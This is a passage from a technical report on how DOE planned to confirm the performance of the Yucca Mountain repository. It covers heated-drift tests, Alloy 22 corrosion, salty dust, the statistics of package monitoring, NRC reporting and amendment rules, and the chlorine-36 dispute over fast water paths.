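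Its other reason was to check the water itself. A lasting change in water levels could mean that groundwater had changed direction or speed, and a change in chemistry could alter sorption. Technetium, for example, moves easily in oxidizing water but much less easily where oxygen is scarce. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff noted that changes in Eh and pH could significantly alter the estimated dose, depending on their size and direction. These measurements could contradict an assumption in the transport model within decades, even if no radionuclide reached a well.

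Local residents had a more immediate reason to want the wells. Nye County's *Work Plan 10* (2003) reports that all water supplies in the southern part of the county come from groundwater, including springs. To protect those supplies, the county designed its own network of monitoring wells along the likely path of contamination. For this purpose, a clean sample is useful in itself because it shows that the water at that well is free of repository radionuclides now.

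## Testing the waste packages and the heated tunnels

The remaining ten activities concern the tunnels, the metal containers and the waste. Five of them need waste packages in place underground, so DOE had only general concepts for them when it applied in 2008. In the table, "heated drift" means the thermally accelerated drift.

| Activity | Method and place | What a result can show before closure |
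|---|---|---|
| Drift inspection | Staff inspect open tunnels; remote vehicles enter selected waste drifts | Rockfall, shifted rails and lost clearance, directly |
| Heated drift: nearby rock | Instruments in boreholes drilled from an observation drift | Whether heat moves water and alters rock as modeled |
| Heated drift: environment inside | Remote sensors and samples | Temperature, humidity and chemistry at the metal surfaces |
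| Heated drift: shape and stability | Cameras and lasers | Movement of hot rock, directly |
| Dust buildup monitoring | Dust from metal samples and tunnel surfaces | Which salts settle on the metal |
| Waste package monitoring | Remote cameras, possibly pressure sensors | Visible damage or an early leak |
| Corrosion testing | Metal samples in laboratory solutions and furnaces | Corrosion rates, and the conditions that start localized attack |
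| Corrosion testing of heated-drift samples | Samples exposed for years, then studied in a laboratory | Whether laboratory results hold underground |
| Waste form testing | Laboratory tests with mock-ups of packages | How an opened package would release radionuclides |
| Seal and backfill testing | Laboratory and field tests | How well the seals resist water and air |

### Why DOE needed an unventilated drift

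Fans keep an ordinary emplacement drift relatively cool and dry while the repository is open. If 15 cubic meters of air pass through a drift each second and warm by 30°C, the air removes about 540 kilowatts of heat, along with some moisture if any is present. After the fans stop for good, that heat goes into the rock. Water near the drift boils, moves outward as vapor, condenses in cooler rock and drains. The Department of Energy expected no liquid water to flow into the drifts for several hundred years after closure. Later the rock cools and water can return. Inspectors might not observe any of these changes in ventilated drifts, even in a century.

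DOE planned to build a drift at repository depth, place real waste packages in it, and close it without active ventilation. From a second, lower tunnel called the observation drift, crews would drill boreholes into the near-field rock, the zone around the heated drift that excavation and heat alter. DOE planned to install the instruments and take baseline measurements early in the emplacement period, then monitor the heated drift until the repository closed. Rock would shield the observation drift from radiation, so staff there could reach many of the borehole instruments for repairs.

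Unlike electric heaters, real waste also emits radiation. The radiation breaks up water molecules and produces reactive chemicals, such as hydrogen peroxide, that can change how metal corrodes. DOE planned to monitor this process, called radiolysis, along with other conditions inside the drift.

The heated drift would still differ from a closed repository. Much of the early heat in spent fuel comes from cesium-137 and strontium-90, which have half-lives of about 30 years. Packages that had spent 60 years in ventilated drifts would have lost about three-quarters of this heat before closure. Fresh packages in an unventilated drift could become hotter than any in the closed repository, unless DOE chose cooler packages or spaced them farther apart.

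A single heated drift also lacks hot neighbors. Heat spreads through rock over a distance of roughly

L = √(κt),

where t is time and κ is the rock's thermal diffusivity, about one-millionth of a square meter per second. The distance is about 6 meters after one year, 11 meters after four years and 56 meters after a century. In a closed repository, heat from neighboring drifts would meet in the rock between them and leave less cool rock through which condensed water could drain.

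The most serious limitation is that the test would probably end before water returned. DOE expected no seepage into the heated drift, so a drip would contradict its model. But 80 years without seepage would support the model only for the hot period, when it predicts the least water. To observe the return of water, DOE would have to cool the drift early, for instance by replacing the waste packages there with cooler ones.

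### The Drift Scale Test

In the Drift Scale Test, DOE had already heated one tunnel, a drift about 50 meters long off the main exploratory tunnel. Nine electric heaters the size of waste packages stood on the floor, and 50 rod-shaped ones extended into the rock on both sides. The heating lasted from December 1997 to January 2002 and brought the drift walls to about 200°C. Researchers then followed the cooling for about four years.

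The rock near the heaters dried out, and moisture built up in cooler rock farther away, broadly as the models had predicted. An insulated video unit traveled along the drift on a gantry and sent back video, still images and infrared images. The Department of Energy (DOE) used them to check the walls, look for seepage and inspect the simulated waste packages. Observers saw no water dripping from the rock into the heated drift. DOE also used measurements from the test to validate its model of how heat, water and chemistry interact.

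The test is good evidence about how heat moves water through rock, but weaker evidence that a closed drift will stay dry. Some vapor escaped through the bulkhead at the drift's entrance, leaving less water to condense in the rock. Heating lasted only four years, and the test covered only one of the two main rock layers that would hold waste. DOE had also run two smaller heating experiments, the Single Heater Test underground and the Large Block Test at nearby Fran Ridge, but neither exposed the rock to radiation from waste. The planned drift would add radiation, a longer heating period and possibly a different rock layer.

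### Following water and rock through the heat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists several methods DOE was considering for testing the near-field rock. Neutron probes in the boreholes would detect hydrogen to estimate how much water the rock contained. Electrical resistance surveys and ground-penetrating radar would map wetter and drier zones between boreholes. Crews would also inject gas and record the pressure response, which indicates how easily gas flows through the fractures.

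No single measurement would be enough to explain a change. If gas began to flow less easily, for example, condensed water might have filled the fractures, minerals might have sealed them, or expanding rock might have squeezed them shut. Neutron readings could show added water, chemical analysis of drill cores could show new minerals, and displacement gauges could detect the squeezing. The cause matters because water may drain away and fractures may reopen as the rock cools, while mineral deposits can permanently alter the paths that carry water around the drift.

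Inside the drift, DOE planned to monitor temperature, humidity, pressure, gases, microbes and thin films of water. Water on a package could have seeped through the rock or condensed from vapor on a cool surface. Chemical analysis could help tell the two apart, because fresh condensation contains few salts, although it may dissolve some from dust.

Cameras and lasers would track the shape of the drift. When rock cannot expand freely, heating raises the stress in it. For rock confined in one direction, the increase is

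σ = EαΔT,

where E is the stiffness, α is the expansion per degree and ΔT is the temperature rise. With a stiffness of 10,000 megapascals, an expansion of 10 millionths per degree and a rise of 100°C, the added stress is 10 megapascals. That is more than the 8 megapascals of original stress in the earlier tunnel example.

Bechtel SAIC expected most of the movement to be inward, especially along the side walls. It planned to survey the drift monthly for up to the first three years, and less often after that if the results matched the predictions. The usual method of measuring between pins on opposite walls might not work, because the waste packages would be in the way.

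Falling rock could affect several parts of the safety case. Rubble can press on drip shields and packages until they fail. It also traps heat around the packages, and a collapsed roof can change how much water seeps in. In its 2004 plan, Bechtel SAIC attributed about half the calculated range of seepage to the geometry of the drifts and their possible collapse.

Drift inspection would extend these checks to the rest of the repository. The Department of Energy planned regular inspections of tunnels without waste and periodic remote inspections of selected emplacement drifts. Inspectors would look for fallen rock, sagging supports, displaced packages and bent rails, and check that enough clearance remained to remove packages. DOE could see these problems directly and might be able to repair them. Corrosion is harder to judge because it may be too slow for a camera to detect.

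### General and localized corrosion

Alloy 22 resists corrosion because a very thin oxide layer, called a passive film, forms on its surface and separates the metal from its surroundings. In general corrosion, metal dissolves slowly and fairly evenly through this film. Localized corrosion begins where the film breaks down, often in a pit or a narrow gap between two surfaces, and can penetrate the metal much faster. Stress can also crack corroding metal, especially near welds.

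A short calculation shows why DOE expected general corrosion to be harmless for so long. Take an Alloy 22 layer 25 millimeters thick that loses 10 nanometers a year, round numbers close to those in DOE's corrosion work. In 100 years it loses

100 × 10 nanometers = 1,000 nanometers,

or one-thousandth of a millimeter. At the same rate, corrosion would take

25,000,000 nanometers / 10 nanometers per year = 2.5 million years

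to penetrate the layer. If the true rate were ten times higher, penetration would still take 250,000 years. To get through within 10,000 years, corrosion would have to remove 2,500 nanometers a year, 250 times the assumed rate.

A laboratory can measure a loss of one-thousandth of a millimeter, which inspectors could not see on a dusty package. A metal sample with a surface of 50 square centimeters would lose about 0.4 milligrams a year at the assumed rate, or about 2 milligrams in five years. In DOE's long-term tests, researchers placed many samples in tanks of solution, then removed and weighed some at set intervals. These repeated measurements show whether corrosion is speeding up or slowing down, which a single weighing at the end would not.

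Electrochemical tests give faster results, usually within a day to a few weeks. Researchers measure the small electric current that flows as metal dissolves. For Alloy 22, a billionth of an ampere per square centimeter corresponds to roughly 10 nanometers of loss a year. They also compare two voltages. The open-circuit potential is the voltage the metal settles at on its own in a solution, and the critical potential is the voltage above which localized corrosion can begin. To use invented numbers, an open-circuit potential of −100 millivolts and a critical potential of +200 millivolts give a margin of 300 millivolts. If hotter, saltier water lowered the critical potential to −150 millivolts, the open-circuit potential would be above it and localized corrosion could begin.

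Without that margin, the earlier calculation no longer applies. A pit that deepened steadily by 10 micrometers a year would penetrate 25 millimeters in 2,500 years, even if the rest of the surface hardly corroded. Researchers have found that localized corrosion of Alloy 22 can slow or stop after it starts. This would help the safety case, but DOE would need evidence that it happens under repository conditions.

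Heat can weaken the alloy by changing its internal structure. The Department of Energy studied these changes by keeping samples in furnaces at five temperatures between 400 and 650°C. Using its models, it predicted that the changes would be insignificant in the base metal at repository temperatures, and it planned further tests to confirm this for welded and cold-worked metal.

The result depends heavily on how scientists extrapolate from hot furnaces to cooler drifts. A common formula for the rate of such a process is

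k = A exp(−Q/RT),

where T is absolute temperature, R is the gas constant, A is a constant, and Q, the activation energy, determines how strongly the rate depends on temperature. If Q is 200 kilojoules per mole, one day at 400°C produces as much change as about 10,000 years at 200°C. If Q is 150, the same day represents only about 230 years. The extrapolation also fails if a different process dominates at the lower temperature.

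DOE planned to place similar metal samples in the heated drift, which it had not done during site characterization. The samples would have the same kinds of welds and heat treatment as the real components. DOE would leave them in the drift for periods from several years up to closure, then test them in the laboratory. If they corroded much faster than the samples in the tanks, DOE would know that its laboratory solutions had not reproduced some condition in the drift.

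### Why salty dust matters

One possible omission is dust, which can contain salts that absorb water from humid air until they dissolve, a process called deliquescence. Patches of brine could therefore form on a package even if no water dripped on it.

High temperature restricts which salts can do this. Above the boiling point, the relative humidity in a drift at ordinary air pressure cannot exceed

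total air pressure / pressure of saturated steam at that temperature.

At the repository's elevation, air pressure is about 90 kilopascals. Saturated steam has a pressure of about 199 kilopascals at 120°C and 618 at 160°C, so the maximum relative humidity is about 45 percent at 120°C and 15 percent at 160°C. Table salt needs a relative humidity of around 75 percent to form brine, so it would stay dry at both temperatures. Calcium chloride can form brine at far lower humidity, and therefore on a much hotter surface. Its brine is also rich in chloride, which attacks the passive film.

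This possibility led to a dispute between DOE and the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, an independent federal body that reviews DOE's scientific work. In late 2003, the Board cited tests in concentrated calcium chloride brines to warn that, under DOE's high-temperature design, localized corrosion was likely to start on many packages during the hot period of roughly 1,000 years after closure. DOE answered in 2004 that such brines were unlikely to form from the dust and water at the site, and that nitrate in the dust would help protect the metal. The Board accepted that corrosion by calcium chloride brine was unlikely but still wanted more evidence about other brines at high temperature.

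The Department of Energy reported that dust from the exploratory tunnel was mostly crushed rock from excavation and that water-soluble ions made up less than 0.5 percent of it. These ions included calcium, sodium, potassium, sulfate, nitrate and chloride. Which brines will form depends on the proportions of the ions, the temperature and the humidity, so a list of ions alone is not enough to predict them.

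The quantity of brine would be small. If 100 grams of dust settled on each square meter and 0.5 percent of it was salt, each square meter would hold half a gram of salt. Mixed with an equal weight of water, the salt would form a film averaging less than one-thousandth of a millimeter thick. This supports DOE's view that the damage would be limited. But the brine would not spread evenly, and even a small amount trapped in a narrow gap could start localized corrosion.

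DOE left localized corrosion caused by dust out of its performance assessment because it judged the consequences to be low, and it planned dust monitoring partly to check this decision. The monitoring tests something the model omits, so it avoids the weakness of the model-based ranking described earlier. DOE planned to collect dust from metal samples in emplacement drifts and from surfaces in the heated drift. Sampling would have to continue because the tunnel dust came from one period of excavation, and decades of ventilation could bring in dust with a different mix of salts.

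### What a century of intact packages could prove

Besides testing samples, DOE planned to monitor real packages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that DOE would inspect a selected group once a year or less often, looking for corrosion on the outside. DOE had not decided how many packages to inspect, but it intended to choose ones that represented different designs and environments. It was also considering sensors to detect a pressure difference between a package's inner and outer vessels, which could help reveal a leak.

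DOE would need to track temperature and correct the pressure readings for it, or it might mistake normal cooling for a failure. If the gas in a sealed space cooled from 150 to 100°C, its pressure would fall by about 12 percent without any leak.

Suppose DOE watches 100 packages for 100 years and none fails. If every package has the same constant chance of failure each year, λ, the chance of seeing no failures in these 10,000 package-years is

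exp(−10,000λ).

To find the highest rate that is compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

exp(−10,000λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.0003 a year.

The perfect record therefore rules out constant failure rates above about 3 in 10,000 a year. But at that rate, the share of packages that would fail within 10,000 years is

1 − exp(−0.0003 × 10,000) = 95 percent.

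Nearly every package could therefore fail during the first regulatory period even if DOE saw no failures in a century. Watching more packages would help, but not enough. If DOE watched 10,000 packages for a century and none failed, it could put an upper limit of about 3 percent on the share that would fail in 10,000 years. Over a million years, the limit would again be 95 percent.

The calculation is also generous because it assumes a constant failure rate. Corrosion thins metal gradually, so a package may have almost no chance of failing in its first century and a high chance much later. The monitored packages would also sit in ventilated drifts, where conditions are milder.

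Monitoring is more useful for finding common manufacturing defects that show up early. If 3 percent of all packages had such a defect, a random sample of 100 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one defective package. If only one package in 1,000 had it, the chance would be about 10 percent.

Confidence in the long-term forecast therefore has to rest on understanding how the metal corrodes, not on the record of intact packages. The Department of Energy (DOE) needs to show that the passive film remains stable, that the voltage margin against localized corrosion persists in the brines that can form, and that heat does not weaken the welds. For this reason, DOE planned to analyze the film's structure and composition. If the film on samples from the heated drift differed from the one in the models, that would be a serious warning even if every package looked intact.

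Alloy 22 has existed only since the 1980s, so there are no ancient objects made of it to examine. Experiments can show that a mechanism explains how samples behave over decades, and can test that mechanism under harsher conditions, but they cannot rule out a slow change that no one has thought to look for.

### Inside a failed package

DOE also had to estimate what would happen after water entered a package. Opening packages underground would be dangerous and would destroy the barrier under study, so DOE planned to use laboratory mock-ups. Researchers would expose waste and package materials to water and humid air and measure how much water collected, how its chemistry changed and how many radionuclides became mobile.

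Water corrodes the steel inside the waste package, and the corrosion products change the water's acidity, which affects how fast the waste dissolves and how much of each radionuclide the water can hold. Rust-like particles may trap radionuclides, or carry them away if the particles are small enough to stay suspended. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that DOE narrowed its general list to four subjects: how the steel's corrosion products control acidity, how they affect water chemistry, how strongly they hold radionuclides, and how readily they form suspended particles.

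Testing steel and waste separately could miss such effects. In 2020, researchers led by a group at Ohio State University reported that corrosion could accelerate where stainless steel was in close contact with glass or ceramic waste forms. Their experiments did not reproduce a Yucca Mountain package, but they support DOE's decision to test the materials together.

### Drip shields and seals

DOE would install the drip shields only shortly before closure, so it could not collect decades of observations on installed shields before deciding whether to close the repository. Nevada raised this timing as an issue in its legal challenge to the license.

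Waiting to install the shields would keep the packages visible to cameras and easier to retrieve. But DOE would then have to place the large titanium shields by remote control in drifts that had been open for decades. Fallen rock, displaced packages or bent rails could prevent this, so inspecting the drifts would also help to show whether installation was still possible.

DOE planned to test samples of the titanium alloys in the laboratory and in the heated drift, and to evaluate the design of the shields. These tests can reveal a problem with the material, but they can't show whether a machine can install a full row of shields correctly after a century. A full-scale trial in an empty drift would test this more directly. DOE could also install a few shields early in the heated drift, though this would make the packages beneath harder to see.

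The seals for shafts, ramps and boreholes would also be installed late, but DOE can test copies of them beforehand. It planned to finish laboratory tests of borehole seals early in construction, and field tests of shaft and ramp seals before applying to close the repository. Researchers would measure how easily water and air passed through the seals. According to Bechtel SAIC, a seal would not have to perform better than the intact rock around it.

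In its 2004 plan, DOE justified testing the seals partly because seals and backfill would limit paths for water, deter intrusion and keep magma from flowing between drifts. In its 2008 application, DOE stated that closing the shafts, ramps and boreholes was not important to the barriers' capability, but it kept the tests because Subpart F requires them.

### Instruments that DOE still had to develop

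When DOE submitted its application, it had no remote device that could collect the planned data in hot, highly radioactive drifts. NRC staff accepted this gap at that stage. Cameras and other remote tools already worked in closed alcoves, and the Drift Scale Test had shown that insulated equipment could work in a hot tunnel, but DOE still had to adapt such equipment to radiation as well as heat. It also did not yet know how it would retrieve metal samples from the heated drift or whether pressure sensors in the packages were practical.

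Instruments that make short visits receive less radiation than instruments left in the drift. If the dose rate near a package were 1 gray an hour, permanently installed electronics that could tolerate 100 grays would last about four days. A vehicle that entered for two hours once a year would take 50 years to receive the same dose. However, short visits cannot provide a continuous record, and a broken vehicle could block the drift.

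Newer sensors could fill part of this gap. Optical fibers can measure temperature and strain along their length while the electronics stay in a cooler, shielded place such as the observation drift. Radiation gradually darkens the glass, so DOE would need radiation-resistant fibers and a way to check their readings. The European Modern2020 project, which ended in 2019, worked on fiber-optic sensors and on wireless transmission through rock and seals. Wireless links could reduce the number of cables through a barrier, but buried transmitters still need power and may have to work for decades without repair.

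Better sensors would give DOE a more complete record of temperature, moisture and rock movement in the heated drift. They would be less useful for assessing corrosion, which depends on chemistry in gaps and films that may be thinner than a thousandth of a millimeter. DOE would still need to recover metal samples and examine them in a laboratory.

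## What happens when a measurement is out of range

At Yucca Mountain, a performance confirmation result beyond its condition limit would start a series of notices, evaluations and proposed changes, most of them handled by DOE. No result would automatically stop work, and the NRC would decide whether to intervene. DOE never used this procedure, because it never began construction. The closest it came to such a case was in the 1990s, when scientists reported traces of bomb-test fallout in rock from the exploratory tunnel.

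### From a result to a report

The process starts when DOE compares its results with the design, as section 63.132(d) requires. If DOE finds "significant differences", it must report to the Commission the differences, their significance for the repository's performance, and any changes it recommends. Paragraph (d) sets no deadline and does not require DOE to stop work in the meantime.

The U.S. Department of Energy described in its license application how it would carry out this duty. With the related sections of the rule added, the steps are:

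1. A result passes the condition limit in its test plan, which DOE treats as a significant difference from the baseline.
2. DOE starts the procedures that lead to notifying the NRC.
3. DOE sends the NRC an evaluation report that compares the result with the construction, design or performance assessment information. "If appropriate", the report also evaluates the difference and proposes corrective action.
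4. DOE works out what the difference and any proposed change would do to the performance assessment, which may mean running the model again.
5. DOE makes the change on its own authority under section 63.44, or applies for an amendment.
6. If the result reveals a deficiency, DOE reports it under section 63.73. This duty can arise at any point in the chain.

NRC staff accepted the reporting procedure in 2014. Its weakness is that DOE sets the limit itself and then decides what is "appropriate" at most of these steps.

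DOE also planned regular reviews of all the results together, which could catch a problem that no single limit would reveal. Suppose the projected dose is proportional to three parameters, and each turns out 50 percent higher than predicted but still within its limit. The dose would be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times the original projection, but none of the three results would trigger a notice to the NRC.

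### Changes that DOE may make on its own

Section 63.44 governs changes, tests and experiments. NRC (1998) modeled its first draft on the equivalent section of the older repository rule and used language similar to a rule for nuclear reactors, whose operators can make minor changes without asking first. In the final text, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, DOE may go ahead without an amendment if the change leaves every condition of its authorization or license intact and meets none of seven criteria. It needs an amendment if the change would:

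- more than minimally increase the frequency of an event sequence it has already analyzed (a chain of events that could expose people to radiation);
- more than minimally increase the consequences of such a sequence;
- more than minimally increase the likelihood that something important to safety or waste isolation will malfunction;
- more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction;
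- make possible a new type of event sequence or a new pathway for radionuclides;
- make possible a malfunction with a different result from any it has analyzed; or
- depart from a method of evaluation used in the safety analysis or the performance assessment.

The rule does not define "minimal". DOE makes the judgment, keeps a written explanation, and reports such changes to the NRC at least every 24 months, so the NRC could learn of a change almost two years after DOE made it. During construction, the Commission can be stricter by listing features that DOE may not alter without 60 days' notice. DOE also needs prior approval to alter the more important ones, and for the most important, the Commission must also give notice of an opportunity for a hearing.

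The criterion on methods would probably come up most often in performance confirmation, because a surprising result may show that a model is wrong. DOE may change an element of an approved method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", but it may not switch to a different method unless the NRC has approved that method for the purpose. DOE might therefore be able to enter a higher seepage value into the existing model without approval, but it would probably need approval to replace the model.

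All seven criteria apply only to what DOE does, not to what it discovers. If mapping revealed a fault that made a barrier more likely to fail, section 63.44 would not require an amendment as long as DOE did not change its design, procedures or methods. If DOE redesigned the drifts to avoid the fault, it might need one. Doing nothing therefore involves the least paperwork under this section, and the pressure to act has to come from the reporting duties and the NRC.

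### Deficiencies and deadlines

Section 63.73 requires DOE to notify the Commission "promptly" of certain deficiencies in the site, design or construction, but it doesn't set a deadline in days. The deficiencies include any that could harm safety "at any future time" if left uncorrected, which is broad enough to cover a dose thousands of years after closure. They also include significant deviations from the design basis and departures from the conditions of the authorization or license.

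The section's firm deadlines come from two other rules. The deadlines for defects in design and construction come from a reactor rule, eCFR's *Conditions of construction permits, early site permits, combined licenses, and manufacturing licenses*. Those for sudden events come from a rule on stored fuel, eCFR's *Reporting requirements for specific events and conditions*.

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
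| Significant difference from a design assumption, 63.132(d) | None stated |
| Deficiency in the site, design or construction, 63.73(a) | "Promptly" |
| Possible defect linked to a substantial safety hazard, 63.73(b) | Evaluation or interim report within 60 days of discovery; a responsible officer informed within 5 working days of the evaluation; the NRC notified within 2 days after that, and in writing within 30 |
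| Declared emergency, 63.73(c) | 1 hour after the declaration |
| Emergency departure from a license condition, or a safety or environmental event that leads to a news release, 63.73(c) | 4 hours |
| Defect in storage equipment important to safety, or a significant loss of confinement, 63.73(c) | 8 hours |
| Failure of required safety equipment that has no backup, 63.73(c) | 24 hours |
| Change made without an amendment, 63.44 | Report at least every 24 months |

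The deadlines measured in hours suit events such as a dropped canister or a failed filter. A slow change in the rock would rarely trigger them, since they cover events involving the waste itself. If DOE cannot finish its evaluation within the 60-day limit, it can send an interim report that gives a completion date, and the rule does not limit how late that date can be.

### What the NRC could do

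The NRC could investigate an out-of-range measurement without waiting for DOE's report. DOE must give NRC inspectors immediate access to the site, provide office space for two full-time inspectors, and make its records available on reasonable notice. The construction records must include the location and amount of any seepage, anomalous conditions and instrument readings, even when no result is out of range. The Commission could also demand more data under section 63.74, which gives it power over tests.

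The Commission is in its strongest position before any waste arrives. The construction authorization can include any conditions the Commission considers necessary, and it must require DOE to report site data that fall outside the predicted limits. If those data undermine the safety case, the Commission can withhold the license to receive waste, so no waste would have to be retrieved.

Once DOE has a license, the Commission can modify, suspend or revoke it "for cause". It can demand written statements from DOE to help it decide. An order could, for example, stop DOE from placing waste in one group of drifts, or it could halt the whole operation. Part 63 does not specify a measured value that would oblige the Commission to issue any such order.

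The Commission can also go to court for an injunction or a civil penalty, and the law provides criminal penalties for willful violations of some sections. An unfavorable measurement does not violate any rule, but concealing it might. The criminal provisions cover section 63.73, on reporting deficiencies, and section 63.44, on unapproved changes. They exclude the four sections of Subpart F but cover section 63.74, which requires DOE to have the program. A civil penalty would probably have limited force against DOE, because DOE would be paying another part of the government with public money.

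At the end of operations, the Commission can refuse the closure amendment that DOE needs under section 63.51. DOE's application must include the updated performance assessment and test results for seals, drip shields and waste packages. Refusal would allow data collection to continue and keep the waste retrievable, but it would leave thousands of packages in open tunnels that need ventilation and maintenance, and waiting would not fix any problem in the rock.

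The last resort is to retrieve the waste. Section 63.111(e) requires a design that lets DOE start removing any or all of it at any time during the 50-year period described earlier. DOE must preserve this option until it has completed performance confirmation and the Commission has reviewed the results. For planning, DOE assumes 100 years before closure, which is well beyond the default period.

Retrieval would also be slow. Under the rule, a schedule is reasonable if removal takes about as long as building and filling the repository. If that took 30 years and DOE began retrieval in year 50, the last package would come out around year 80. The rule requires a design that allows retrieval, but it doesn't identify a finding that would make retrieval compulsory. To order retrieval, the Commission would have to rely on its general powers over the license, and DOE would need somewhere to put the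 waste.

### Judgment and fixed triggers

An out-of-range measurement does not trigger an automatic stop because the Commission applies the "reasonable expectation" standard to the full record. One parameter rarely settles whether the repository will comply. For example, seepage may be higher than predicted while corrosion is slower, and the recalculated dose may be lower than before.

Automatic stops would also delay emplacement. In the earlier example of 20 parameters compared once a year, false alarms occurred about once a year. If each one halted emplacement for six months, DOE would lose roughly half its working time. Stopping also has risks, since spent fuel would accumulate at the surface and retrieval would expose workers to radiation. And if passing a limit closed the site, DOE would have a strong reason to set very wide limits or to measure things that never change.

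The main argument for fixed triggers is that DOE has a stake in the judgments it makes. It sets the limit, decides whether the result is significant, and proposes the response, but it also has a schedule to keep and has already spent billions of dollars. Delay favors continuing because more waste goes underground in the meantime. At 200 packages a year, a five-year evaluation would leave DOE with 1,000 more packages to remove if the waste had to come out. A trigger set in advance would also let Nevada know what DOE would accept as evidence against the site.

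The older repository rule, Part 60, came close to setting a trigger. It required groundwater to take at least 1,000 years to travel from the disturbed rock around the repository to the accessible environment along the fastest likely path, though the Commission could approve a different figure.

Judgment is better than a trigger for deciding the fate of the site, but worse for deciding what happens during the evaluation. Instead of closing the repository, a trigger could, for example, pause emplacement in the affected drifts when a result passed its condition limit. The pause would last until DOE had sent its evaluation, due by a fixed date, and NRC staff had replied. False alarms would be much less disruptive because the pause would be short and local. The Commission could impose this as a license condition under section 63.42 without rewriting Part 63. It would restore part of what the Commission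 left out of the 1983 text, the requirement to plan a response before the data come in.

### An invented case: water in a sealed alcove

Everything in this example is invented, including the condition limit, because DOE had not written its test plan for seepage. DOE has been placing waste for 12 years and monitors ten sealed alcoves. In one alcove, the model predicts about 10 liters of dripping water a year, and the test plan sets the condition limit at 30 liters. Staff collect 45 liters that year.

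| Step | Who decides | How it could end in no action |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the water | DOE's lead scientist | It is condensation, or water left over from construction |
| Compare it with the limit | DOE | The test plan uses a five-year average, which is still below 30 liters |
| Notify the NRC | DOE | NRC staff wait for the evaluation |
| Judge the significance | DOE | The model already allows for a few unusually wet spots |
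| Rerun the performance assessment | DOE's modelers | The projected dose stays far below the limit |
| Choose a response | DOE, or the NRC if an amendment is necessary | DOE keeps the design as it is |
| Decide whether this is a deficiency | DOE, though the NRC may disagree | DOE concludes that long-term safety is unaffected |
| Review the report | NRC staff, and the Commission if the license may change | The NRC accepts the report, or leaves the question until closure |

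The argument about wet spots could be perfectly sound. Suppose the model gives each alcove a 3 percent chance of exceeding 30 liters. With ten independent alcoves, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26 percent.

One wet alcove is therefore weak evidence against the model. A second would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of two or more is only about 3.5 percent if the model is right. The sensible next step would be to open more alcoves in similar rock, which the NRC could require under section 63.74 if DOE did not propose it.

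Rerunning the performance assessment is the step most likely to end the matter. Say the projected dose was 0.2 millirem a year, a quarter of the repository turns out to resemble the wet alcove, and the dose from that quarter rises in proportion to the seepage. The new projection is

0.2 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 4.5) = 0.375 millirem,

against a limit of 15. Even if the whole repository were as wet as the alcove, the projection would be only 0.9. DOE could report, correctly, that the repository still complied.

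That answer depends on the drip shields and waste packages lasting as long as the model assumes. DOE also uses the seepage model to predict conditions in future climates far wetter than today's, and an error of a factor of four and a half under present rainfall might be larger or smaller under heavier rain. Part 63 requires multiple barriers as well as a dose below the limit, so NRC staff would have grounds to ask how much the upper natural barrier was still contributing.

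If DOE decided to act, the remedy it chose would determine who had to approve it. Leaving the wet stretch of rock empty might not require an amendment, provided the displaced packages did not raise the density in other drifts above the license limit. Installing drip shields early would protect the packages directly, but if the shields made the waste substantially harder to retrieve, section 63.46 would require an amendment unless the license already allowed early installation.

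### The chlorine-36 dispute

The real case also concerned water moving faster than expected. Cosmic rays produce small amounts of chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine. Nuclear tests in the Pacific in the 1950s and early 1960s produced far more, and it fell to earth worldwide. Like tritium from bomb tests, this "bomb-pulse" chlorine is a sign of water that left the surface within roughly the past 50 years.

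Los Alamos National Laboratory began looking for chlorine-36 in 1995, while crews were digging the exploratory tunnel. Its scientists rinsed salts out of rock samples and measured the ratio of chlorine-36 to all chlorine. A draft report in April 1996 covered 52 samples and found chlorine-36 clustered at five places in the first 3,400 meters of the tunnel, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Tainted rocks found*. A later Los Alamos paper, *Chlorine-36 investigations of groundwater infiltration in the Exploratory Studies Facility*, interpreted the highest ratios as evidence of water travel times of less than 40 years.

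*Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Paces and Roback, 2006) gives the fullest account. The ratio of chlorine-36 to total chlorine is about 500 parts per quadrillion in rain in the present climate, and it reached about 1,100 during the last ice age. Los Alamos used a cutoff of 1,250, derived statistically from the background samples. By 1998, 37 of its 288 samples had exceeded the cutoff, at depths of 200 to 300 meters. Fifteen percent of the samples from faults, fractures and similar features exceeded it, compared with only 4 percent of those taken at regular intervals.

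The result mattered because DOE expected the Paintbrush nonwelded tuff, the softer layer above the repository, to hold water back for much longer. Peer reviewers convened by DOE in 1998 concluded that bomb fallout was the only plausible explanation, though they did not examine contamination in detail. Contamination was a concern because crews had drilled one surface borehole with equipment used earlier at a nuclear rocket test site, where the soil contained very high levels of chlorine-36.

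DOE then asked the US Geological Survey to repeat the work independently. In 1999, crews drilled 50 new boreholes from the tunnel into two fault zones where Los Alamos had found many high ratios. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made the first measurements and found nothing above 248. However, its method had pulverized the rock and released chloride that had been locked inside since the rock formed, with a ratio of only about 40. If a sample held one part of rainwater chloride at 2,000 and nine parts of rock chloride at 40, the measured ratio would be

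(2,000 + 9 × 40) / 10 = 236,

and the bomb pulse would disappear. After a series of experiments, the laboratories agreed on a gentler one-hour rinse.

The gentler method did not settle the question. The Geological Survey and Livermore tested 34 samples from around the Sundance fault, and the ratios ranged from 137 to 615, all far below the cutoff. If 15 percent of the rock there carried a bomb pulse and the samples were independent, the chance of missing it in all 34 would be less than 1 percent. If only 4 percent did, the chance would be about one in four. But the drilling plan Paces and Roback describe was meant to give a high probability of hitting fast paths, so finding no bomb pulse was surprising.

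The laboratories also tested drill core from a short side tunnel near the same fault. Livermore's six samples gave ratios of 226 to 717, and Los Alamos's seven gave 1,016 to 8,558. But when both laboratories processed rinses that the Geological Survey had prepared from the new boreholes, their results agreed within the margin of error. This suggests that the disagreement came from the choice, handling or crushing of the rock rather than from the final measurement.

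Tritium measurements narrowed the disagreement, because water from some faulted areas contained enough tritium to indicate recent rain. The Geological Survey classified water as modern above 2.0 tritium units and Los Alamos above 1.4, so Los Alamos found modern water in more places. The remaining question was how common the fast paths were and how much water they carried.

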